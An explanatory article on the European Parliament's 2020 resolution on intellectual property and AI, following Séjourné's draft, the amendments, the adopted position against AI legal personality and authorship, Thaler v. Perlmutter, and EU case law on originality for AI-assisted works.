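# Stéphane Séjourné's report on authorship and copyright for AI-generated works

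## The report and how its position changed during 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies. It set out Parliament's views on how patents, copyright and other intellectual property rights should apply to AI. One passage concerns AI-generated works, meaning pictures, texts or music in which an AI system, not a human, chose the expressive content. EU copyright law had no express rule for these works, and members of Parliament disagreed about whether anyone should hold rights in them. Stéphane Séjourné, the French member who wrote the first draft in April, favoured copyright for some of them, but by October Parliament doubted that they could qualify.

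In 2020 Séjourné belonged to Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal group. The Committee on Legal Affairs made him rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and plenary. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists six shadow rapporteurs, one for each of the other political groups, who followed the file and negotiated its wording. Séjourné became France's foreign minister in January 2024 and an executive vice-president of the European Commission, responsible for industrial strategy, in December 2024.

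Séjourné's report was an own-initiative report, which states Parliament's position without making law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament formally request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament used this stronger instrument for two other AI reports in the same week, one on ethics by the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, which included a draft regulation, and one on civil liability by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* identified Séjourné's as the non-legislative report of the three, and the International Trademark Association's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) described it as a set of non-binding political recommendations.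 The resolution does not bind courts or require member states to amend their copyright acts, but it does show the Commission what kind of proposal a large majority of members was ready to support in 2020.

Much of the report deals with subjects other than copyright, including the conditions for patenting AI inventions, the protection of trade secrets, and access to the data that developers need.

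### Four terms from copyright law

Authorship is the status of having created a work. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Trends and developments in artificial intelligence* (2020), EU law presumes that the person named as the author on a work is its author, which allows that person to start infringement proceedings.

Ownership means holding the rights in a work, and the owner is often not the author. A novelist who transfers her copyright to a publisher remains the author of the novel. Under the EU's 2009 directive on computer programs, an employer exercises the economic rights in a program that an employee writes as part of the job, unless their contract provides otherwise. A company can therefore hold rights in a work it did not create.

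Copyright protects a work only if it is original, meaning that it is its author's own intellectual creation. The author must have made creative choices that show in the result, so a picture that nobody composed is a hard case. Artistic quality and the effort involved are irrelevant.

Related rights are separate from copyright and protect people and firms other than authors, such as performers, record producers and broadcasters. Several of them reward investment and do not require originality. For example, a record producer can hold a right in a recording of birdsong, even though the song has no legal author.

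### The draft of April 2020

The committee published Séjourné's draft on 24 April 2020 and discussed it on 12 May, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI* (2020). The barnoldlaw blog post *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020) reprints the draft resolution and the reasons Séjourné attached to it.

Two paragraphs of the draft deal with authorship and copyright. In paragraph 9, Séjourné wrote that it "would not be appropriate" to seek to give AI legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. This part hardly changed during 2020.

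In paragraph 10, Séjourné first wrote that "consideration must be given" to protecting AI-generated technical and artistic creations, to encourage this form of creation. He then took the view that some AI-generated works can count as equivalent to intellectual works and "could therefore be protected by copyright". Finally, he recommended giving the rights to "the person who prepares and publishes a work lawfully", unless the designer of the technology had expressly reserved the right to use the work in that way.

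Séjourné's wording is firmer on ownership than on eligibility. His "must" requires only that somebody consider the matter, and on eligibility, which everything else depends on, he wrote "could". Yet he then recommended an owner without saying that this would apply only if the works qualified. A reader who skipped to the end of the paragraph would have thought the question of eligibility was settled.

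Séjourné was more careful in the April document's explanatory statement, which gives the rapporteur's reasons and is not put to a vote. He argued that copyright might be based more on the creative result than on the process, but he proposed only an assessment "of the advisability of granting copyright" to whoever prepares and publishes the work. He also limited the possible owner to a natural person, meaning a human being. Paragraph 10, on which members would vote, said only "the person", which in legal usage can include a company.

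### The amendments of May 2020

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee tabled 142 amendments, dated 27 May. Thirteen of them, numbers 98 to 110, concern paragraph 10 or would add a new paragraph right after it. Parltrack lists most of them under the names of the members who tabled them.

Some members wanted to remove the paragraph. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, proposed deleting it in amendment 98. In a separate amendment he wrote that intellectual property rights protect human-generated work, and warned that AI creations on the market could reduce human creators' pay and concentrate the market in favour of AI owners. Patrick Breyer, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, proposed in amendment 101 to replace the paragraph with the opposite position, that robots and AI "shall not be considered as authors" and that what they produce "shall not be eligible to copyright protection". He based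 this on the continental European idea that an intellectual creation expresses its author's personality. Parts of his wording reappeared in October in a weaker form.

Others wanted to postpone the question. József Szájer, a Hungarian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), very probably wanted to delete paragraph 10 too. His amendment 99 appears in the record as a heading with no text, as do the deletions of the next paragraph. In place of paragraph 10 he proposed amendment 108, in which Parliament would only suggest assessing whether certain AI-generated works could be protected by copyright and who might own any rights. Amendment 105, which Parltrack lists under both Gilles Lebreton and Gunnar Beck of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, had a similar effect. It changed "can" to "could" in the passage on equivalence with intellectual works, removed the ownership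 rule, and recommended that "the issue of copyright on such works be carefully assessed".

A larger group kept Séjourné's structure and worked on its details:

- Amendment 102, from the Socialists Eva Kaili and Evelyne Gebhardt, added that output derived from copyright-protected material needs the permission of the copyright holders, unless an exception applies.
- Amendment 103, from García del Blanco, limited protection to cases where "the same or similar creative results" justify it. He also wanted the owner to be the person who "creates, prepares and publishes" the work; Séjourné's rule had not mentioned creating.
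- Amendment 104, from Voss, extended the paragraph to inventions and patents, and specified that rights should go only to a person, a legal entity or a company.
- Amendment 106, from Emmanuel Maurel, the Left's shadow rapporteur, dropped the designer's power to reserve the use of the work.

The other amendments had less effect on the central question. Parltrack's procedure page lists no author for amendments 100 and 110, and its text of amendment 100 stops where the changes begin. Amendment 107, which Breyer supported, concerned better data on who owns which works. In amendment 109, García del Blanco asked for protection of human creators who use AI as a supporting tool. Amendment 110 called for caution about protecting creations that AI generates "autonomously and entirely", since this could undermine the principle of originality and bring such output into competition with human authors.

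The disagreement did not follow party lines. Benifei wanted to delete paragraph 10, while Kaili, Gebhardt and García del Blanco, who sat in the same group, wanted to improve it. Within the EPP, Voss wanted to widen the protection, while Szájer wanted only to study it. Parltrack lists six amendments by Séjourné to his own draft, most of them about patents and none about paragraph 10.

### From the committee to the plenary

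The committee settled these differences in compromise amendments, which it approved in the days before its final vote, and tabled its report for plenary on 2 October 2020. By then it had distinguished technical creations from artistic ones. Digital Watch's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI* (2020) highlighted the committee's view that technical creations "must be protected" to encourage investment and give businesses legal certainty. The European Parliament's summary of the committee report refers more cautiously to rights "potentially granted on creations generated by AI".

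Members debated the report on 19 October together with five others on AI and digital services. According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, Séjourné said the question of his report was who holds the intellectual property right in a work generated entirely by AI, but he did not answer it. He said the report's recommendations were not meant to discourage human creation, and named three of them: refusing legal personality to AI, distinguishing creation with the help of AI from creation entirely by AI, and adopting a broad data strategy. He did not mention copyright for AI-generated works or the owner he had proposed in April. Much of his case for the report concerned innovation. He pointed to 3.3 million patent applications in the previous year and asked the Commission for a "reset" on intellectual property.

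The next day Parliament adopted the resolution by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. The result is weak evidence that members agreed on copyright in particular. Parltrack lists separate roll-call votes on paragraph 9 and on two parts of paragraph 18, but none on the copyright passage in paragraphs 13 to 15. A member could have disliked those paragraphs and still voted for the resolution, which was largely about patents, data and competitiveness.

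### The adopted text

In resolution P9_TA(2020)0277, the European Parliament (2020) kept Séjourné's wording that it "would not be appropriate" to give AI legal personality, and added as a reason that doing so would harm the incentives of human creators. Though politely worded, this rejection is unconditional. The European Parliament's own summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), states more bluntly that AI "should not be endowed with legal personality".

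Parliament also took a firmer position on AI-assisted works, in which a human makes the creative choices and uses AI as a tool. Séjourné had said in April that it is "sometimes difficult" to tell AI-assisted works from AI-generated ones. Voss proposed calling the distinction important instead, and Parliament did so. It added that the existing rules continue to apply where an author uses AI only as a tool. That sentence originated in the Committee on Culture and Education, where Sabine Verheyen, a German Christian Democrat, had proposed nearly the same wording.

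Parliament was much more hesitant about works that AI produces autonomously. It considered that they "might not be eligible for copyright protection", because originality is tied to a natural person and the concept of intellectual creation refers to the author's personality. The reasoning is recognisably Breyer's, but his "shall not" had become "might not". His version would have excluded these works from copyright, while the adopted clause only expresses doubt. Even so, Parliament began with the obstacle to protection, whereas Séjourné had begun in April with the possibility of it.

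Parliament then asked the Commission to support a horizontal, evidence-based and technologically neutral approach to uniform copyright provisions for AI-generated works, "if it is considered that such works could be eligible". It did not specify who would decide whether they were eligible. In the spring, the culture committee had worked on a similar call without this condition. The condition meant that Parliament favoured uniform EU rules if there were to be any, but did not commit itself to copyright for AI-generated works.

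The ownership clause changed the most. Parliament recommended that ownership of rights, "if any", should go only to natural or legal persons who created the work lawfully, and only with the copyright holder's permission where the work uses protected material, unless an exception applies. The words "if any" add a condition that paragraph 10 lacked in April. The restriction to natural or legal persons resembles Voss's amendment, and the permission requirement resembles Kaili and Gebhardt's. Parliament dropped the designer's reservation, as Maurel had wished, and also removed the reference to the person who "prepares and publishes".

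In April, Séjourné treated technical and artistic creations alike, asking for consideration of both. In October, Parliament kept the word "must" only for technical creations. It held that those generated by AI must be protected under intellectual property law, without adding "might" or "if any", and gave investment and legal certainty as its reasons. It did not name the right that should provide this protection, and patent law has its own conditions, so even this was not a rule that anyone could apply.

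The resolution does not include the proposal to assess who should receive copyright in an AI-generated work. Parliament did suggest assessing the impact of AI on the current system of patents, trade marks, designs, copyright and related rights, but Séjourné's April draft also contained that general suggestion, in a different paragraph. The specific proposal appears in his explanatory statement. He appears to have reused at least part of that statement in October, since the article *Authorless AI-assisted productions* quotes two passages from the October report that match the April statement word for word. The article attributes them to Parliament, although they are the rapporteur's own reasons. Szájer's amendment 108 would have put the assessment of ownership into the resolution, giving it Parliament's authority.

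## Why AI should have neither legal personality nor authorship

In October 2020, Parliament unconditionally rejected legal personality for AI but only doubted that AI-generated works could qualify for copyright. These positions are compatible because whether an AI system can be a legal person, whether it can be an author, and whether anyone can hold rights in its output are separate legal questions.

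### Persons, authors and protected works

A company is a legal person that can buy, license and sue over copyrights, but under EU law it does not create a work as an author does. Its employees make the creative choices. The 2009 directive on computer programs lets member states treat a company as the author of a program, but this changes only who is legally considered the author.

Conversely, some authors have been unable to own copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeal ruling about an AI-generated picture, the D.C. Circuit gave the example of married women in the nineteenth century. Copyright law protected their books even though other laws barred them from owning the copyrights.

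Rights can also exist in the output of a machine that is neither a person nor an author. British legislators protected computer-generated works without making computers legal persons. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Contradictions of computer generated works protection* (2023) criticised this protection as inconsistent with the rest of the statute. Séjourné's April draft similarly rejected legal personality for AI but suggested copyright for some of its output.

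Refusing legal personality to an AI system therefore rules out only the system itself as a copyright owner. Granting it personality would not make its output eligible for copyright. An AI system with legal personality could buy the copyright in a novel, as a company can, but the pictures it generated would still fail the EU's originality test.

### The incentive argument

In paragraph 9 of the draft, Séjourné gave no reason for refusing AI legal personality. He noted that automating the creative process raises questions about ownership, and considered "in this connection" that legal personality would be inappropriate. He came closer to a reason in his explanatory statement, which barnoldlaw reprints, where he wrote that human intervention "remains fundamental" to programming AI, selecting its data and applying its results, and that a self-aware AI still seemed "very futuristic". But he did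 not connect either remark to legal personality.

Amendment 94 supplied the missing reason. Parltrack's procedure page does not show who tabled it. It kept Séjourné's sentence and added a reference to the "negative impact" that such a possibility would have on the incentives for human creators. Parliament adopted this addition almost word for word in paragraph 13, and limited the paragraph to content of an artistic nature. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

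1. When AI automates artistic creation, it can be unclear who owns the rights in the result.
2. Making the AI system a legal person would be one way to provide an owner.
3. Doing so would weaken the incentives of human creators.
4. The EU should not promote AI at the expense of human creators.
5. It would therefore be inappropriate to give AI legal personality.

The principle that AI should not advance at human creators' expense comes from paragraph 6 of the resolution, where the European Parliament applied it to policies that encourage creators to use AI. Few members would have disputed it. The claim that legal personality for AI would weaken human creators' incentives is the weak point, because Parliament gave no evidence for it and did not explain how it would happen.

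Competition from cheap AI output could harm human creators. Benifei's warning about their pay, which Parltrack also records in an amendment for the internal market committee, applied to AI creations "if marketed". A publisher that can get a cover picture for almost nothing will commission fewer illustrators, whether or not the AI system is a legal person.

Copyright in the output would matter more, though it could help or harm illustrators. Owners could charge more for AI-generated pictures, which would reduce the pressure on illustrators' prices, but the extra revenue would also encourage firms to produce more pictures. Without copyright, anyone could copy the pictures, so only human illustrators could offer an exclusive right to an image.

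Another possible harm is diverted income. If AI-generated songs earned royalties from the same pool as human songs, musicians would receive a smaller share, whoever held the rights to the AI-generated songs. If the AI system held them, whoever controlled the system would in practice control the money. In paragraph 14, Parliament listed fair remuneration and market concentration among the problems of AI-generated works, without mentioning legal personality.

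Human creators might also lose status if machines were named as authors. A poet, for example, may care about belonging to a group that does not include software. Letting a machine own property would not cause this harm, since companies have owned copyrights for generations without being regarded as poets. Parliament did not mention status, and its loss would be hard to measure.

Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so an AI system that was both a legal person and an author could keep its rights indefinitely if nobody switched it off. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a fixed term.

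The incentive argument is thus a better reason for denying protection to AI output than for denying personality to AI systems. Parliament did not deny all AI output protection in 2020, but Cyprus Mail's *EU calls for fair pay for creators* (2026) reports that in March 2026 members wanted to exclude fully AI-generated content from copyright. Their rapporteur, Axel Voss, had proposed in 2020 that paragraph 10 be widened to cover patents. If nobody can hold copyright in fully AI-generated content, it makes no difference to copyright whether the machine is a person.

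### The case for AI personality

The article *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* attacks Parliament's position, pointing out that companies have no conscience either, yet the law makes them persons. It calls the concern for human creators "state protectionism" and predicts that it will fail, as the protection of established telecommunications companies did. It also argues that personality would help people whom AI harms, since they could make a claim against one identifiable entity instead of tracing a chain of developers and operators across several countries.

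The comparison with companies shows that a legal person need not have a mind, but not that AI needs a new kind of personality. A developer can already set up a company to run an AI system, hold any rights and answer claims. The article itself expects humans to run AI much as they run corporations, so it is hard to see what another legal person would add. It also concedes that some people could use personality to escape liability, and that the law should perhaps not allow it in those cases.

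Parliament's argument is weak and the charge of protectionism is overstated, because refusing AI legal personality does little to protect illustrators from competition when people can still sell AI-generated pictures.

A different economic argument comes from Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who argued the losing side in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. He told the US Patent and Trademark Office that AI does not respond to financial incentives but that its owners and developers do. Copyright in the output would reward them for building and using creative systems. This is a reason to protect the output, which a human or a company could own. But it is doubtful that owners and developers need the reward. Tang, Karanicolas and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, their comments to the US Copyright Office, that the technology had "undoubtedly flourished" while the law refused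 to protect AI-generated works.

### Authorship as communication and responsibility

An older argument against machine authors does not depend on money. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a book is a speech its author makes to the public, and that an unauthorised printer wrongs the author by delivering the speech without permission. On this view, an author is someone who addresses other people and means something by it. Authors also answer for what they publish. Michel Foucault argued in 1969 that texts came to have authors to the extent that authors could be punished for them. The subject of a libellous biography can demand a correction, an apology or damages from its author. A text generator can print an apology, but on this view it counts as one only if a person adopts the words.

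Defenders of machine authorship prefer to judge the work itself. Yanisky-Ravid and Velez-Hernandez, in *Copyrightability of Artworks Produced by Creative Robots and Originality*, start from the fact that autonomous systems produce works that would qualify for copyright if humans had made them. Readers can be moved by a poem without knowing who wrote it, and copyright protects anonymous books. Séjourné leans the same way in his explanatory statement, where he wrote that AI-generated and traditional creation share the aim of expanding cultural heritage.

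Anonymous books are a weak counterexample, because a writer exists and could come forward. The shared aim more plausibly belongs to the people who run the system. The argument from results is stronger when it concerns the value of the work. An AI-generated poem may be worth reading and perhaps worth protecting, but this does not make the machine its author.

The argument from communication is therefore a better reason for Parliament to reject machine authorship than the incentive argument. It would hold even if no human creator lost any income. But if someone built a machine that could mean what it said and be held to it, the argument would no longer exclude that machine. The argument also has little bearing on property, since a company that has never addressed anyone in Kant's sense can still own a copyright.

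### The 2017 resolution on robotics

The European Parliament had considered a form of machine personality three years earlier. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, it asked the Commission to examine several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. Most involved insurance and compensation funds. The last was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a specific legal status "in the long run", as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

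The purpose was to compensate people harmed by robots. Members were concerned that when a robot makes autonomous decisions, the usual rules might not identify anyone who has to pay. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because of something it learned on the street, and the victim can prove neither a manufacturing defect nor a mistake by the owner. If the robot were an electronic person with insurance or a fund behind it, it could pay. The status would thus mainly have given robots a duty to compensate victims, rather than a right such as copyright ownership.

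Parliament did not connect electronic personality with copyright. In its paragraph on intellectual property, it said that existing legal regimes could be "readily applied" to robotics and asked for a horizontal and technologically neutral approach, a phrase it reused in 2020 for AI-generated works. The explanatory statement attached to the 2017 report did call for criteria for "own intellectual creation" in works produced by computers or robots, but those criteria concerned which works to protect, and Parliament did not vote on the statement.

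In the text it adopted in 2017, Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality along with other options, and said that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human. CMS wrote in 2020 that the Legal Affairs Committee seemed to have changed its position, because an earlier draft report had said that AI machines should have legal personality. That overstates the change, at least compared with the adopted text.

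Parliament did change its position on liability, however. In its separate resolution on civil liability in October 2020, it said that giving AI systems legal personality was "not necessary", dropping an option it had wanted the Commission to explore. It had no earlier position on copyright to abandon. The adopted intellectual property resolution cites the 2017 text among the documents Parliament took into account, which Séjourné's April draft did not, but it does not comment on the difference.

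### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler gave the courts an unusually clear case of a machine named as author. He had built an AI system, the Creativity Machine, and in May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture it had generated, which he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "created autonomously by machine".

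The Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and both times he confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional, and that he owned the picture anyway under the work-made-for-hire rule, which gives an employer the copyright in an employee's work. The Office rejected these arguments, partly because he had no contract with the machine. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, did the same on 18 March 2025.

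The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeal court looked at how the statute uses the word. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which presupposes the ability to own property. The copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. Transfers need the owner's signature. The statute refers to authors' nationality and domicile, and to the intentions of people who write a work together. It treats machines as tools that have owners.

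The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. It did not treat any one feature, such as having children or owning property, as essential, since some authors are childless and married women who were authors once could not own property. Parliament links authorship to legal personality, but most of the court's reasons would remain even if Congress made the Creativity Machine a legal person that could own property and perhaps sign contracts.

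The court also noted that the Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, and that an expert commission set up by Congress had concluded in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument". That description poorly fits a system whose pictures surprise its own user, but the court used it only as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976.

Thaler argued that authors need not be human, and his best counterexample was the corporation. Under the rule on works made for hire, American law treats a corporation as the author of what its employees create. The court replied that under the statute, the employer is only "considered the author". A human must first create the work, and the law then gives the employer the author's position.

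The court also discussed incentives. Members of Parliament feared that recognising machines would discourage humans. The judges said instead that refusing to recognise them would not reduce the number of original works, because machines do not respond to economic incentives and people could still obtain rights in works they made with the help of AI. This argument does not depend on predicting how human artists would react, but it only partly answers Abbott's point, since a firm that invests in fully autonomous production would still get no copyright in the results. The court said that such policy arguments were for Congress. It also allowed that humans might one day build machines that respond to incentives, and mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*.

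On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This ended the case but did not endorse the appeal court's reasoning. The question had also changed by then. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, the petition asked whether AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can be copyrighted. This question is about the output, so one could answer yes without calling the machine an author.

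Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) called the dispute "an easy case making good law", at least as the judges had presented it. It was easy because Thaler had insisted for years that no human had contributed to the picture. He first argued in the district court that he was the author himself because he had instructed and directed the machine. The district court and the appeals court both held that he had raised the argument too late, so neither decided whether directing an AI system can make someone an author.

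## Human intellectual creation and the line between assisted and generated works

Thaler argued in the American courts that he was the author because he had directed his machine, but he raised this too late. In the EU, such an argument would depend on the originality test, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed in cases about newspaper articles, photographs, cheese, clothes and furniture.

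### The Court of Justice's test

EU legislation has no general definition of a work, so the Court has supplied one. In *Infopaq* (2009), a dispute over short extracts from newspaper articles, it held that copyright applies to material that is its author's own intellectual creation. Nobody can own single words, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *Originality in the Age of AI*, the Court held that writers achieve originality only by choosing, ordering and combining them.

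*Painer* (2011) concerned portrait photographs of a child that newspapers later printed. The Court held that even a simple portrait leaves room for creative choices. The photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting before taking the picture, the framing and angle while taking it, and the developing technique or editing program afterwards. The ruling is especially useful for assessing works made with AI, because the Court looked for human choices before, during and after a machine recorded the picture.

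A work also needs an identifiable form. In *Levola Hengelo* (2018), a cheese producer claimed copyright in the taste of a spread. The Court rejected the claim because nobody could identify a taste precisely and objectively with the technology of the time. AI-generated texts and pictures easily meet this condition. In *Cofemel* (2019), a case about clothes, the Court required only an original creation expressed in such a form. It added that an attractive appearance does not in itself show that the designer made free, personal choices.

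The most recent major ruling, *Mio/konektra* of 4 December 2025, concerned dining tables and modular furniture. The CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that a free choice is not always a creative one. A designer who could paint a table any colour and picks white has chosen freely, but the choice may reveal nothing of her personality. Her intentions count only if she has expressed them in the table. The Court also refused to set a stricter test for furniture than for other works.

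In *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l'intelligence artificielle*, the French legal scholars Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) argue that if the same test applies to everything, a member state can neither raise nor lower it because the author used an AI system. They wrote the report for the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA), which advises France's culture minister, but the views in it are their own. They also report that France's highest civil court applied *Mio/konektra* in April 2026, in another furniture case. The court held that judges may not presume that choices were creative and must explain how they reflect the author's personality.

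### A four-step test for AI output

The European Commission published a study on AI and intellectual property on 25 November 2020, five weeks after Parliament's vote. Its copyright part turned the Court's rulings into a test for AI output. As one of the researchers, Hugenholtz (2025), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, restates it, the output is a protected work if:

1. it belongs to the literary, scientific or artistic domain;
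2. it is the product of some human intellectual effort;
3. it results from a human author's creative choices;
4. those choices are expressed in the output.

Nearly all AI-generated texts, pictures and songs pass the first two steps, so the last two usually decide the case. To find the creative choices, the researchers adapted *Painer* and divided the creative process into conception, execution and "redaction" (selecting, editing and finishing). AI systems do most of the execution, but people can still make creative choices when they plan the work and when they turn drafts into a final version.

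Users often cannot predict what an AI system will produce. The researchers explained on Kluwer Copyright Blog that they did not regard this as an obstacle, provided that the result stays within the user's general intention. A watercolour painter cannot fully predict how the pigment will run either. But almost any picture of a cat matches the general intention of someone who asked for a cat, so the fourth step has to exclude users who determined little more than the subject.

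The study concluded that EU copyright law needed no immediate change. It treated AI systems mainly as tools, assuming that fully autonomous creation would not exist in the foreseeable future. In April, Séjourné had instead started with AI-generated works and reasons for protecting them.

### Séjourné's arguments for protection

In his explanatory statement, reprinted by barnoldlaw, Séjourné conceded that originality "could constitute an obstacle", since it requires the mark of an author's personality. But he thought the law was moving towards "an objective concept of relative novelty". A court could then protect an AI-generated song if it differed enough from earlier songs, regardless of who or what composed it.

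Novelty and originality are different. Two photographers standing side by side may take almost the same picture of a bridge, and each can hold copyright in her own. A page of random letters is almost certainly new, but it is nobody's intellectual creation. The Court did not follow the trend that Séjourné described, and held in *Mio/konektra* that the mere possibility of a similar creation is no reason to refuse protection.

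His claim had some basis in national case law. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier cite a French judgment of 1942 that refused copyright because the work was not new. They think courts confuse originality with novelty more easily when design law, which does require novelty, can also protect the object.

Séjourné was also right that the test had become more objective in another sense, since judges now look for creative choices in the object instead of trying to reconstruct the author's state of mind. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier welcome this change, but they reject protecting an object merely because it looks like a work. They quote the French scholar André Lucas, who warned that a fully objective approach would extend copyright to the scribbles of very young children, and even to what animals and AI produce.

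Séjourné came close to taking that step when he gave the creative result priority over the creative process. His example was The Next Rembrandt, a portrait in Rembrandt's style that a team presented in 2016 after digitising 346 of the painter's works for an AI system to process.

Existing law gives this argument some support. In court, authorship does not depend on whether a work is good or whether the author made it with her own hands. When rheumatism prevented Auguste Renoir from sculpting, Richard Guino made sculptures from his ideas and instructions, and French courts later recognised both men as authors. But Renoir qualified because of his contribution to the process, which a court could not have discovered from the finished sculptures alone.

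The Next Rembrandt is also a poor example of a work without a human author. The Commission's researchers thought that it would most likely qualify under the existing test, because people had clearly contributed creatively at several stages. The portrait would support Séjourné's argument only if nobody had made creative choices. It would then have no author, however beautiful it was, like a rock that the wind has worn into the shape of a face.

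Séjourné had a more practical concern about performers. He feared that a singer who records a song written by an AI system would have no rights in her performance, because related rights imply that the song itself has copyright. Taken literally, this is wrong, since a pianist who records a Beethoven sonata has a performer's right although the sonata is not under copyright. But the 1961 Rome Convention defines performers as people who perform "literary or artistic works", and an AI-generated song may not legally be a work.

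The gap is therefore possible, but lawmakers could close it by widening the definition of a performer, since the Convention allows countries to protect artists who do not perform works. Copyright in the song would be an indirect remedy, and under Séjourné's proposal that copyright would go to the person who prepared and published the song, who might not be the singer.

### The objection in amendment 110

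Amendment 110 gave two reasons for caution about protecting fully AI-generated works: competition with human authors, which would exist with or without copyright, and the risk to the principle of originality.

The argument about originality is the better one, and *Mio/konektra* has since strengthened it. Because the Court applies one test to every kind of work, it could not easily drop the requirement of a human author for AI-generated pictures and keep it for photographs and tables. It would also find it harder to explain why skill and labour alone are not enough, as it held in *Football Dataco* (2012), a database case. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by creating a separate right with its own conditions, so the objection applies to copyright but not to every form of protection.

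Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier report that in April 2026, AI-generated tracks made up 44% of new music on the streaming service Deezer. If all these tracks had copyright, songwriters would face many more potential claims that they had copied a melody. Creating a similar tune independently is not infringement, but a songwriter may have to convince a court that she did so.

### Where assistance ends

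Amendment 97, in the version on Parltrack, would have stated that AI-assisted and AI-generated creations need different treatment, "as only the latter ones create new regulatory challenges". Parliament adopted the distinction in October but did not say how to draw it, although Séjourné had admitted that this was difficult in recital K, one of the introductory statements in his draft.

The word "only" in amendment 97 goes too far. A court can apply the ordinary rules once it knows that a work is AI-assisted, but it first has to find out who made the creative choices, and AI makes that harder. As Wery (2026) points out in *Créer avec l'IA*, courts faced a milder version of this problem with photography, although an AI system is far more autonomous than a camera.

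Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier use more categories than Parliament did. Apart from purely human creations, they distinguish:

- hybrid productions, in which a human plays an active part;
- hybrid creations, which are those hybrid productions that pass the originality test, and which copyright protects;
- synthetic productions, which an AI system generates without significant human involvement, and which copyright does not protect.

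Hybrid creations correspond roughly to Parliament's AI-assisted works. The broader category of hybrid productions is useful because a person can be active without being creative, for example by pressing "generate" repeatedly without influencing how the pictures look.

To distinguish assisted from generated works, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier examine the design and prompts before generation, the user's guidance during it, and the selection, retouching or integration afterwards. At each stage, they ask whether the user directed the result creatively or left the decisive choices to the machine. Generic instructions, repeated attempts without a new creative direction, and acceptance of the raw output suggest delegation. Creative direction at one stage is enough, provided it is visible in the result.

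For borderline cases, they also ask whether any other user with equally generic instructions would have obtained much the same expressive features. This is a sensible way to identify a picture to which the user contributed nothing. But it should not decide a case alone, because the Court held in *Mio/konektra* that the likelihood of a similar independent creation is never decisive.

Courts also need evidence of how a work was made. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would first require whoever disputes the copyright to produce concrete signs that no human made the decisive choices. The claimant would then have to show that they made the choices visible in the work, for example with earlier versions or a record of the prompts. Two German courts have reasoned this way. In December 2025, a Frankfurt court dismissed a challenge that relied on the abstract probability of AI use. In April 2026, a Düsseldorf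 appeal court refused protection to a claimant who would not explain their creative choices.

This procedure makes the difficulty in recital K manageable, but it can reward people who hide their use of AI. The Commission's researchers warned in 2020 that publishers might falsely name a human author to benefit from the legal presumption of authorship.

### From a retouched photograph to an autonomous agent

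In the easiest case, a photographer uses AI to remove a litter bin from a street scene. She keeps her copyright in the photograph because her framing, angle and light remain visible. If she asks the system to turn the scene into an oil painting, her composition may survive, but the system determines the brushwork and colours.

The US Copyright Office has considered a similar image, "Rose Enigma", for which an artist gave an AI system a drawing of a face and flowers. Wolters Kluwer explains that the artist's protection covers only what came from the drawing, such as the position of the nose and lips and the arrangement of the rosebuds. An EU court would probably reach a similar result, since the CJEU protects only an author's own creative elements.

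A single short prompt will usually fail the test. The Municipal Court of Prague decided such a case on 11 October 2023. The claimant had asked an AI system for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only their hands showing. Hugenholtz reports that the court found insufficient evidence of human authorship and regarded the prompt as an unprotected idea at best. The claimant chose the subject, but the system determined the shape of the hands, the light and most of the composition. A user who writes a long and original prompt may have copyright in the prompt as a text, but that does not automatically give her copyright in the picture.

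The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu* on 27 November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, choosing and revising prompts and adjusting the settings until he was satisfied. The court found that these choices reflected his personal expression and recognised his copyright against a blogger who had used the picture without permission. Chinese rulings do not bind EU courts, but Hugenholtz thinks the Beijing court seems to have applied the criteria of the 2020 study. The two decisions are compatible, because Li could show much more creative work than the claimant in Prague.

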